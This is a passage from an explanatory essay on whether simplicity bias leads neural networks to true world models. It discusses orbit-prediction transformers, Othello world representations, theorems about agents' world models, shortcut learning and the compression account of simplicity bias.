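There is also evidence that one measure of simplicity can work across quite different domains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, approximated networks' outputs with polynomials along lines between data points. Networks that needed higher powers tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Adding a penalty on high powers improved results in image classification, text classification and reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. This suggests that the domain matters less than some other results imply. But a penalty can help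 on many tasks even if the best amount of complexity differs between them, because the network can still become complex where the data require it.

### Why images suit neural networks

If the conditional view is right, some fact about images should explain why the usual bias suits them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) looks for that fact in the statistics of photographs. It begins with work from the 1990s by Ruderman and Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much the brightness varied at different levels of detail. Each time the detail became twice as fine, the strength of the variation fell by a factor of about 3.5. This pattern hardly changed when Ruderman converted every pixel to pure black or white.

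Ruderman attributed the pattern to scenes being made up of objects. Two pixels that show the same object usually have similar brightness, and objects appear in many sizes because some are larger or closer than others. He reproduced the pattern with a model in which cardboard shapes of different sizes, each painted a random shade of gray, fall on top of one another. Levi and Oz later found a similar regularity in several image datasets used to train networks, including handwritten digits and clothing, but not in random noise.

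These statistics concern pairs of pixels, which may not be enough to tell classes apart. Suppose each image has three pixels, each black or white. The number of white pixels is always even in one class and always odd in the other, and all the allowed patterns are equally common. Any two pixels then show the same four combinations equally often in both classes, so only all three together reveal the class. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks must be learning such higher-order correlations. They report that statistics of three pixels begin to separate sevens from fours in handwritten digits.

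They also suggest a link to simplicity. Nearby pixels usually have similar brightness, so images are smooth in a sense, and gradient descent tends to find smooth functions. They conjecture that this match helps explain why networks do well on images. The weaker results on tables fit the conjecture, since neighboring columns needn't have similar values. But smoothness means different things for images and classifiers. An image is smooth if brightness changes gradually from one pixel to the next, while a classifier is smooth if its answer changes gradually as the whole image changes. The first doesn't guarantee the second, so the conjecture needs a further argument.

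Batterman and Woodward think these regularities come mostly from the world, because objects produce them before anyone builds a dataset. Sterkenburg and colleagues raised the alternative that much of the regularity comes from people's choices in building the dataset. The people who made CIFAR-10, for example, chose ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks, that are easier to separate than ten species of frog would be. Such choices can matter even if nobody puts a pattern in by hand, because a network that can try a huge number of patterns and favors simple ones can use whichever simple ones the dataset contains.

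Both explanations may be partly right, but they have different implications for whether a simplicity bias favors true world models. A network that learns simple patterns may be learning something about objects in the world if those objects make the data simple, but it may learn more about how people classify things if the simplicity comes from the choice of categories.

### Four questions that separate the positions

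The three positions are compatible with many of the same results, but they lead to different expectations about four factual questions.

| Question | Simple functions are likelier to be true | Simplicity only helps prediction | It depends on domain and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do networks that predict accurately contain a true model of the process behind their data? | Usually, and more often as predictions improve | No general tendency, since different internal structures can predict equally well | Yes, if the process is simple for that network's design and encoding |
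| If a shortcut and the true rule both fit the data, which do networks learn? | Usually the true rule, at least with varied data | Whichever is simpler, true or not | It changes with the design, the encoding and the data |
| Do separately trained networks become more alike, and is that a sign of truth? | Yes, because they approach the same reality | They may, but they can share errors as easily as truths | They agree if their designs and data are similar, and less otherwise |
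| If a text contains truths and falsehoods, do networks favor the truths? | Yes, because truths fit together and take fewer bits to describe | No, they learn to predict what people write | Only if the falsehoods are harder to describe than the truths |

A few examples won't settle any of these questions. The view that simplicity only helps prediction allows some networks to contain true models, so only a regular pattern of such networks would count against it. Defenders of the conditional view could explain any result afterward by saying that the description language did or didn't suit the domain. To test their view, they have to name the relevant feature in advance and show that changing it changes what the network learns.

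## Whether accurate prediction requires a model of the underlying process

The argument that a simplicity bias favors true world models assumes that a function that predicts well does so by modeling the process that produced the data. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues challenges this assumption because it predicted planets' positions accurately but gave the wrong forces.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

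The researchers trained the network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The positions, recorded at regular intervals, came to 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the data. Even 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

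Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to output forces, then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of the network's answers. One was cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance. The researchers also tried a very basic learner that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search on its answers gave Newton's law every time.

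The network may not have used these five formulas. In the units of the simulation, at least one of them hardly varies over the range of masses in the data, so the search may have found no pattern in the network's inaccurate answers. But the network clearly hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could use for the new task.

A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, just as heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, but the force on the planet does, so nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the further training, so the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do depend on both masses. The search then gave a force proportional to *m*₁/*e*^*r*. This force falls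 to about 0.01% of its value as the distance increases from one unit to ten, compared with 1% for Newton's.

The researchers also tested three large language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, without saying that these values were forces, and asked for the other 440. Most answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and provides little evidence about current models.

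### Testing whether a network relies on states

Forces are only one quantity that a network might have learned. Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. It examines the network's outputs, whereas an ordinary probe examines its internal activations. They expect a network that has learned a world model to use it when learning something new from a few examples.

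In the simplest case, a walker starts on the first of five squares in a line and can move left, move right or stay. The moves "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to the third square. The researchers first train a network to predict valid moves. They then label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on 100 examples, and check its answers for other sequences. They do this for 100 random labelings, starting from the original network each time.

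If the network relies on the walker's position, two sequences should get the same answer under every labeling when they end on the same square, and should often get different answers when they end on different squares. The test scores these two properties separately, from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. Both scores are needed because a network that always outputs 1 treats equal states alike but never distinguishes different ones.

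The table gives the scores for the line and for the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary.

| Network | Line: same state alike | Line: different states apart | Othello: same state alike | Othello: different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
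| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After training on moves, both networks' top predictions were always valid on the line and valid more than 99% of the time in Othello. But on the line, only the LSTM came close to relying on the walker's position. The LSTM's design suits a task in which each move updates a position, which fits the view that a network's architecture acts as a description language. In Othello, training on moves didn't improve the transformer's scores.

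For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

This test is demanding because a network could compute the state internally and use it to predict orbits, but still rely on something else when it learns a new task from 100 examples. So a low score is good evidence that the network doesn't generalize from the state, but weaker evidence that the state is missing. Vafa also told MIT that the question was whether AI models had so far gone from making predictions to having world models, not whether they could.

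### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed, starting with how it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Every token starts out with random numbers unrelated to those of the other tokens, so the network has to learn from the data that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501.

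The network had learned this map only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's internal numbers had an R² of about 0.86. That is enough to locate a planet approximately, but a circular orbit broke up into four blurry clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them. In a simpler experiment with one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

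They therefore trained new networks on simulated orbits of a single planet, with the coordinates entered directly as numbers. At first, small errors built up when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely solved this. The new networks predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used tokens at every amount of training data tested.

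But accurate positions weren't enough to produce accurate forces, which also depended on the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and for the size, shape and direction of its elliptical orbit.

| Positions in the context | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
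| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The networks with long contexts also predicted better over long periods.

A short calculation shows why a context of two positions leads to forces. Suppose a planet moves around the sun in a circle of radius 1, each orbit takes 6.28 units of time, and we record its position every 0.2 units. If we assume that the planet simply repeats its last step in a straight line, we miss its next position by 0.040. Newton's law adds the sun's pull:

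next position = current position + last step − 0.04 × current position / *r*³.

Here 0.04 is the square of the time interval. With the pull included, the error is only 0.00013. A network given only two positions can hardly be this accurate unless it computes something equivalent to the pull. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require only two, so their knowledge of physics is much of the reason the network learned forces.

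Longer contexts also reduce the effect of random errors in the recorded positions. Suppose an object moves in a straight line and each recorded position has a random error of about 1 unit. If we extend the line through the last two positions for 50 more steps, the error grows to about 71 units. If we fit a line to the last 100 positions and extend that by 50 steps, the error is about 0.36 units. Fitting an ellipse to many positions has a similar advantage over calculating a force from two.

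It isn't obvious which of the two models is simpler, and nobody has measured the complexity of the two networks. Newton's rule is short and covers every orbit. An ellipse takes several numbers to describe, and predicting the planet's position at a given time also requires a rule for its changing speed. But the ellipse stays the same for the whole orbit, while the force changes at every step.

Both models are also true of these data, because Newton's law implies that a single planet orbiting a fixed sun follows an ellipse. Newton's model explains more, because it includes the cause of the motion. If a second planet's pull became important, we could add it to Newton's rule, but the ellipse would no longer be right. Liu and colleagues generated their orbits by calculating the effect of gravity, so the network that computes forces matches their data-generating process more closely. Vafa and colleagues,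 however, calculated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A network that had learned ellipses would have closely matched the program that generated their data and could still have failed the force test.

The experiment provides little evidence about simplicity bias, which concerns choices among functions that fit equally well. The network with 100 positions could have ignored all but the last two, but it apparently learned ellipses because they gave better predictions from noisy positions. This is evidence against the idea that better prediction always brings a network closer to the underlying cause. It also supports the conditional view, because changing the network's design changed which true model it learned.

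A probe can read a quantity that the network doesn't use, and Liu and colleagues had to know in advance which quantities to look for.

### What Othello networks know about the board

Experiments with the board game Othello provide better evidence about what a network uses, because researchers have changed the network's internal values and observed the effects. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color.

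In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, giving it only the lists of moves and never the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they excluded from training all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was only 0.02%, so memorizing games can't explain the result.

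"Emergent World Representations" trained probes to read the board from the activations of a network that predicts Othello moves. The probes got only 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The paper also describes changing the activations until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed color. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

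These probes were small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe may have computed the board itself instead of finding it in the model. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg resolved most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network represents each disc as belonging to either the player whose turn it is or the opponent, and that linear probes can recover the board in these terms. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, which requires combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do that.

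How the network works out the board is less clear. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, the network probably combines many local rules. One is roughly that if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistakes.

The network seems to find legal moves in a similarly piecemeal way. Under the game's single rule about trapping a line of discs, 1,036 arrangements of discs make some move legal. In just three of the network's layers, the researchers found neurons that detect about 75% of these arrangements almost perfectly. The network seems to have learned many special cases of a rule that a person can state in one sentence.

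Readers who commented on the interim report argued that this large set of rules may be what a sensible algorithm looks like in a transformer. Replaying a game move by move can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers and must do much of its work in parallel. A short program that checks every square in turn becomes a long list of separate checks if they all run at once. If a short recipe could generate all the network's rules, its algorithm would have a short description, however many parts it had. The report doesn't settle whether such a recipe exists. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a one-layer network, which is too shallow to replay the game move by move.

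A network that uses rough rules can still have a true model of the board, as long as the rules usually give the right position. Vafa and colleagues found a different limitation. Their transformer was worse at telling two different boards apart when both allowed the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. They also trained another kind of network, Mamba, to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

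The researchers suggest that the networks often recover only enough of the board to calculate the next legal moves. This makes sense for a transformer, which can look back at the full list of moves each time it makes a prediction. It doesn't need to work out a disc's color until that color affects which moves are legal.

The networks still learned a lot about the board. A transformer trained on moves, then trained further to predict which color had more discs, was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without the earlier training. This task requires information about the whole board, so the network must have learned more than a list of legal moves. It most plausibly has a partly true model of the board, which is most accurate for the parts that affect the next move.

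### When simplicity recovers hidden variables

Zhang and colleagues showed that if a network has only one task, recovering the hidden bits behind its data is no simpler than solving the task directly. With many tasks, recovering the bits can be simpler because the network needs to do it only once.

For example, suppose there are two hidden bits, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each +1 or −1. The network observes *x*₁ = *z*₁ and *x*₂ = *z*₁*z*₂. It can recover *z*₁ as *x*₁, and *z*₂ as *x*₁*x*₂ because *z*₁² = 1. These two functions have degrees 1 and 2, for a total degree of 3.

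Now suppose each task is a different weighted sum of the hidden bits, such as *z*₁ + 3*z*₂. This sum has degree 1 in the hidden bits but degree 2 in the observations, where it becomes *x*₁ + 3*x*₁*x*₂.

| Number of tasks | Total degree, solving directly | Total degree, recovering the hidden bits first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 13 |

A learner that prefers the lowest total degree will recover the hidden bits once it has more than three such tasks. This preference is essential because both methods fit the data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a language model to predict the next word has a similar effect, since it amounts to training on a very large number of tasks.

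The result also depends on the tasks being simple in terms of the hidden bits. If every task were instead a weighted sum of *x*₁ and *x*₂, the network could solve each one with degree 1, and recovering *z*₂ would only add complexity. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps the necessary information is equally complex on average, so a preference for simplicity could not favor the true one.

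The main theorem avoids this by assuming that tasks of low degree in the hidden bits are somewhat more likely. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the solution with the lowest total degree recovers all the hidden bits, up to their order and signs. The proof assumes that the observations determine the hidden bits exactly, that every combination of hidden bits can occur, and that training finds the solution with the lowest degree. The network's architecture must also measure degree in a way that agrees with the tasks, or the simplest solution may scramble the hidden bits.

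This is the clearest case in which a simplicity bias provably leads to a true world model. But the theorem assumes that tasks tend to be simple in terms of the true variables, which is much of what anyone must show to argue that simple functions are more likely to be true. In the example, as with "green" and "grue", neither pair of variables is simpler in itself, and only the choice of tasks favors *z*₁ and *z*₂. A low-degree bias finds the variables that make the tasks simplest, and these are the true variables only if the world produces tasks that are simple in terms of them.

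### What capable agents have to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves another theorem with a similar conclusion, without assuming a preference for simplicity. The theorem concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its design or training.

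Their proof extracts these predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light 35% of the time, and we want to test whether an agent has learned this. We offer it a bet on 20 pulls. If its first action is A, it succeeds when the light comes on at most *k* times. If its first action is B, it succeeds when the light comes on more than *k* times. The probability that the light comes on at most 6 times is about 42%, so for *k* = 6 the best choice is B. The probability that it comes on at most 7 times is about 60%, so for *k* = 7 the best choice is A. A perfect agent switches from B to A at *k* = 7, and we can estimate the light's probability as 7/20, or 35%.

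Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for some failure. Suppose an agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to *n* steps. If an action leads to some result with probability *P*, we can estimate *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 50% and δ = 10%, the maximum error is about 25 percentage points for goals of 10 steps, 7.5 points for 100 steps and 0.75 points for 10,000 steps. Rare events are harder to recover. For *P* = 0.1% and 100 steps, the maximum error is almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned about such events at all. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need such a model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action.

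The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the complete state. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is simple, so under these conditions any competent agent must have a world model, however complex the agent is.

However, the world model in Richens and colleagues' theorem is less demanding than the one Vafa and colleagues were looking for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many different things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean the approximate probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. The orbit network had something similar, because it could predict where the planets would go next, but it had no correct law of force. The agent in the theorem sees the real states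 directly, so it doesn't have to discover them. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain information about the probabilities, not that the agent uses it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state or choose their actions partly at random. The agent's chance of success must then be more than half the best possible chance, and the goals must still concern the real states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can perform perfectly without modeling the underlying world. For example, in an environment where every state looks the same, an agent can predict all its observations without representing any differences between states.

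Networks that learn from text or recorded positions are closer to this second case, because their training measures only how well they predict observations. To guarantee that they model the hidden process, we would need a reason they can't succeed without modeling it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives one such reason by proving that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximately correct causal model. Ordinary training on a single source of data doesn't require a network to handle such shifts.

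## What networks learn when a shortcut is simpler than the true rule

A network trained on a single source of data can predict well with a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but does not depend on the feature that determines the answer. If the shortcut is simpler than the true rule, a simplicity bias favors the shortcut, just as it led the Boolean networks to functions simpler than their targets.

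### Networks that ignore the complex feature

The best-known demonstration is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Its artificial data had two classes, and each example had 50 features. The first feature was positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single cut-off separated them. Each of the other 49 features also separated the classes perfectly, but in five alternating bands, which takes four cut-offs. A network could therefore classify every example correctly using any one of the 50 features.

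To find out which features the trained networks used, the researchers scrambled some features by giving each example the values of another example chosen at random. When they scrambled the simple feature, the networks' score for distinguishing the classes fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, no better than chance. Scrambling all 49 complex features at once changed neither the score nor the networks' confidence. But when the researchers removed the simple feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks learned the complex features and got everything right.

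The same thing happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

In these experiments the simple feature was as reliable as the complex ones, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on data from the same source. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature uninformative about the class in 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while each complex feature (now with seven bands) still allowed 100%. The networks used the simple feature anyway and got about 95% of new examples right. The simplicity bias therefore reduced accuracy even on data from the same source, as it did on the tables and arithmetic tasks where a weaker bias did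 better. Averaging several networks did not get them to use the complex features.

Natural images also contain shortcuts. People recognize solid objects mainly by shape, but many image classifiers rely more on texture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than like an ordinary cat's. Texture works for most photographs because most cats have fur and elephants don't. This regularity is real, even though fur isn't what makes an animal a cat.

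### Counting the bits for the rule and the data

Whether more data would lead a network to give up a shortcut depends on how much better the true rule predicts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat a network as a learner that minimizes the length of a two-part code:

total bits = bits for the rule + number of examples × bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained.

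The second part is the log loss of the rule's predictions. A yes-or-no rule that is right about 95% of the time has a log loss of roughly 0.3 bits per example, and one that is right 99.4% of the time has a log loss of about 0.05 bits.

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits per example to encode, while the true rule takes 500 bits and leaves 0.05. The true rule takes 480 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits on every example, so its total description is shorter after 480/0.25 = 1,920 examples.

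| Examples | Total for the shortcut | Total for the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 bits | 505 bits |
| 1,000 | 320 bits | 550 bits |
| 1,920 | 596 bits | 596 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,020 bits | 1,000 bits |

If the shortcut also left only 0.05 bits per example, its total would stay 480 bits lower no matter how many examples were added. For instance, if every waterbird in a set of photographs is over water, adding more such photographs will never favor a rule about birds over a rule about backgrounds.

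More data can also cause a learner to abandon the true rule. A third rule might take 5,000 bits to describe but leave only 0.01 bits per example, because it exploits many small peculiarities of where the data were collected. Its total number of bits would fall below the true rule's after 4,500/0.04 = 112,500 examples. The learner would then choose the true rule only between 1,920 and 112,500 examples.

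### Colored digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested both kinds of switch by training small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The images came from two sources. In the first, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the second the colors were reversed.

In one experiment, three quarters of the digit images came from the same source, so color alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. Networks trained on few images relied mostly on color, while those trained on more images relied on shape.

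In the other experiment, the two sources were equally common, so color alone didn't help predict the label. The researchers also reversed 15% of the labels at random, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. But every image now had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along one edge. Each source had its own 50 watermark patterns, so a network that memorized all 100 could identify the source. The source and color together always determined the label, even when it had been reversed.

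With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape, but with more data they switched to the watermarks. The switch made them more accurate on similar images, but the watermark rule would fail on images with new watermarks. The rule is true in a sense, since the researchers did choose each color from the source and the label, but it doesn't describe digits. A simplicity bias had kept the networks from learning it while data were limited.

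To predict when the networks would switch, Marty and colleagues had to measure each rule's description length in bits. They trained networks on data in which only one kind of feature was informative, and tested them on further examples as the training set grew. They then added up how much higher the log loss was on early predictions than on the final ones, and took this total as the rule's description length. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it.

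The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. Less reliable colors made the networks switch to shape earlier, and more watermark patterns made them switch to watermarks later, as the theory predicts. These results strongly support the account for these networks, which had only two hidden layers. In tasks with many partly reliable features, a network may combine several of them, and the calculation doesn't yet cover that case. Even in the tasks tested, the networks changed gradually from one feature to the other, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

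### Whether varied data remove the shortcut

Those who think simple functions are more likely to be true can reply that networks learn shortcuts because their training data is narrow. In a broad enough dataset, every shortcut fails on some examples. A network relying on shortcuts would then need a different one for each situation or a long list of exceptions, so the true rule would be the simplest one that fits all the data.

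The two-part code supports this reply. Suppose the shortcut still takes 20 bits to describe and the true rule takes 500, but the true rule is never wrong. The table shows how much data it takes before the true rule gives the shorter total code.

| Share of examples where the shortcut fails | Examples needed | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | No amount is enough | None |
| 0.1% | 42,000 | 42 |
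| 1% | 5,900 | 59 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

A learner that minimized total bits would therefore need no more than about a hundred counterexamples.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), provides experimental support. In one task, transformers saw colored balls drawn from one of many urns and had to predict the next color. They could either memorize the contents of every training urn and work out which one the balls came from, or estimate the proportions from the balls drawn so far, much as Laplace's rule does. The second method works for any urn, and its rule stays the same size as the list of urns to memorize grows. When the training data included enough urns, the transformers used this general rule, even though memorizing would have predicted the training data slightly better.

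But with an intermediate number of urns, the transformers learned the general rule first and then switched to memorizing as training continued. Longer training had the same effect here as more data had in the watermark experiment.

The kind of variety in the training data matters too. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that control robots, including three trained on a collection of more than a million recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation, all three went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with its own tasks and surroundings. If two datasets share no tasks and no camera positions, a network can always tell from the camera position which dataset's tasks to expect, however varied each dataset is.

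Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem with a real robot arm. They trained a network further on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and it learned to choose the task by the camera position and ignore the instruction. They then added recordings of a third task from both positions. This broke the link between position and task, which eliminated the shortcut and raised the success rate on new combinations of task and camera from 20% to 75%. But in a simulation, increasing the number of camera positions from two to ten reduced success to zero, because each task had its own position and the added variety did not break the link.

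Large models that learn from images and text have much broader training data but still use some shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about photographs with misleading features, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day. None of the 15 models they tested beat random guessing (40.7%), although the models answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly.

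These scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers chose questions that one of the models, GPT-4o, had answered wrongly. They started with 11,225 of its errors and confirmed a shortcut in only about 1% of them. Their checks were strict, so the real share may be higher, but the low figure gives some support to the idea that broad data remove most simple shortcuts.

Yang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on artificial images with many misleading features. Its accuracy on photographs with other misleading features rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something more general than a list of shortcuts to avoid. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that some of models' ordinary accuracy comes from shortcuts. Alternatively, the model may have learned a new shortcut, since the answer suggested by the most striking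 object was usually wrong in the new training data.

Broad training also doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut later. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, started with language models already trained on about 3 trillion tokens. They trained these models further on factual sentences in which each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, then completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in the pattern of another type of fact. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed the result as long as the pattern stayed the same. A model with 1 billion parameters lost almost as much accuracy when the pattern changed, so the larger model's size didn't help.

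In this extra training, the pattern always matched the type of fact, so ignoring it would not have improved the models' accuracy on the training data. The results for models without this training were mixed. Changing the pattern reduced one model's accuracy by 37 percentage points on a test of classifying messages as positive or negative, but another model lost only 3 points on a test about pairs of sentences. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Varied data clearly help, but the results fit the conditional view better than the claim that broad data generally lead networks to the true rule.

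### Easy to learn or short to describe

Networks may prefer shortcuts because the shortcuts have short descriptions, or because gradient descent finds them quickly. Arguments from the universal prior concern short descriptions, so they don't apply directly if networks learn whatever gradient descent finds most quickly.

Parity shows that a rule can be short but hard to learn. A network can compute the parity of a fixed set of input bits exactly with one more hidden unit than there are bits. But Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a standard form of gradient descent, with some random noise added, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of bits. For almost all settings of the weights, small changes barely affect how well the output matches the parity, so gradient descent gets no useful direction and moves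 at random. Ordinary algebra can find the rule from a modest number of examples, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task in which a shortcut competes with a short true rule. The right answer depended on whether the first two inputs differed, while the third input usually matched the answer. With 100 inputs, specifying one takes about 7 bits and specifying a pair takes about 12, so the true rule is only slightly longer than the shortcut. A learner that minimized total bits would need only a few counterexamples to the shortcut to prefer the true rule.

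In one simulation, the shortcut failed on 10% of examples, so each training step included about 500 counterexamples. The network's weights for the shortcut still grew exponentially, while those for the true rule stayed small. The shortcut uses only the third input, which is correlated with the answer by itself, so gradient descent can start using it immediately. The true rule combines the first two inputs, neither of which is useful alone. Once the shortcut gets most examples right, those examples produce little error, which slows further learning.

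LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if counterexamples to the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up getting almost all of them wrong, even with enough data that it would have learned the true rule if there were no shortcut. When counterexamples are more common, their early evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units.

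A preference for short descriptions also doesn't easily explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments relied on the unreliable feature. That feature could account for only 95% of the examples, yet the networks got between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples right. Since they ignored the complex features, they had apparently memorized many of the remaining examples. Memorizing hundreds of examples takes far more bits than specifying the six cut-offs needed to use a complex feature.

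Hermann and colleagues changed how easy a feature was to learn without making its description longer. They trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's color gave information about the class. "Use the circle's color" is as short a rule as "use the square's color", but the classifier favored the larger shape's color, even when it predicted the class less reliably.

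More data can make a rule harder to learn. In one comparison of transformers learning parity, *Sometimes less is more* reports that a network twice as wide, trained for twice as many steps on 30 times as many examples, did worse than the smaller one. The extra examples slowed training so much that the larger network didn't even fit its training data, whereas in a two-part code they can only favor the more accurate rule. Extra data still hurt, but less, when the number of steps increased in proportion to it.

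Marty and colleagues measured a rule's length by how quickly a network learns it, so their results are compatible with this. By that measure, parity is a long rule for ordinary networks. We would need a separate reason to expect true rules to be short by this measure, as we would with any other description language.

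## Whether agreement between networks is a sign of truth

Scientists trust a result more when several teams reach it independently. If separately trained networks represent the world in the same way, their agreement might likewise be evidence that the representation is true. This would be useful because researchers can rarely check a network's internal states directly against the process that generated its data.

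### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that capable networks are becoming more alike because they all learn from the same world. A photograph and its caption are two records of the same scene, so a network trained only on images and another trained only on text could arrive at the same statistical model of the events behind both. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects.

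Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of this convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer options.
- **Large capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Networks prefer simple fits to the data, and Huh and colleagues think larger networks do so more strongly.

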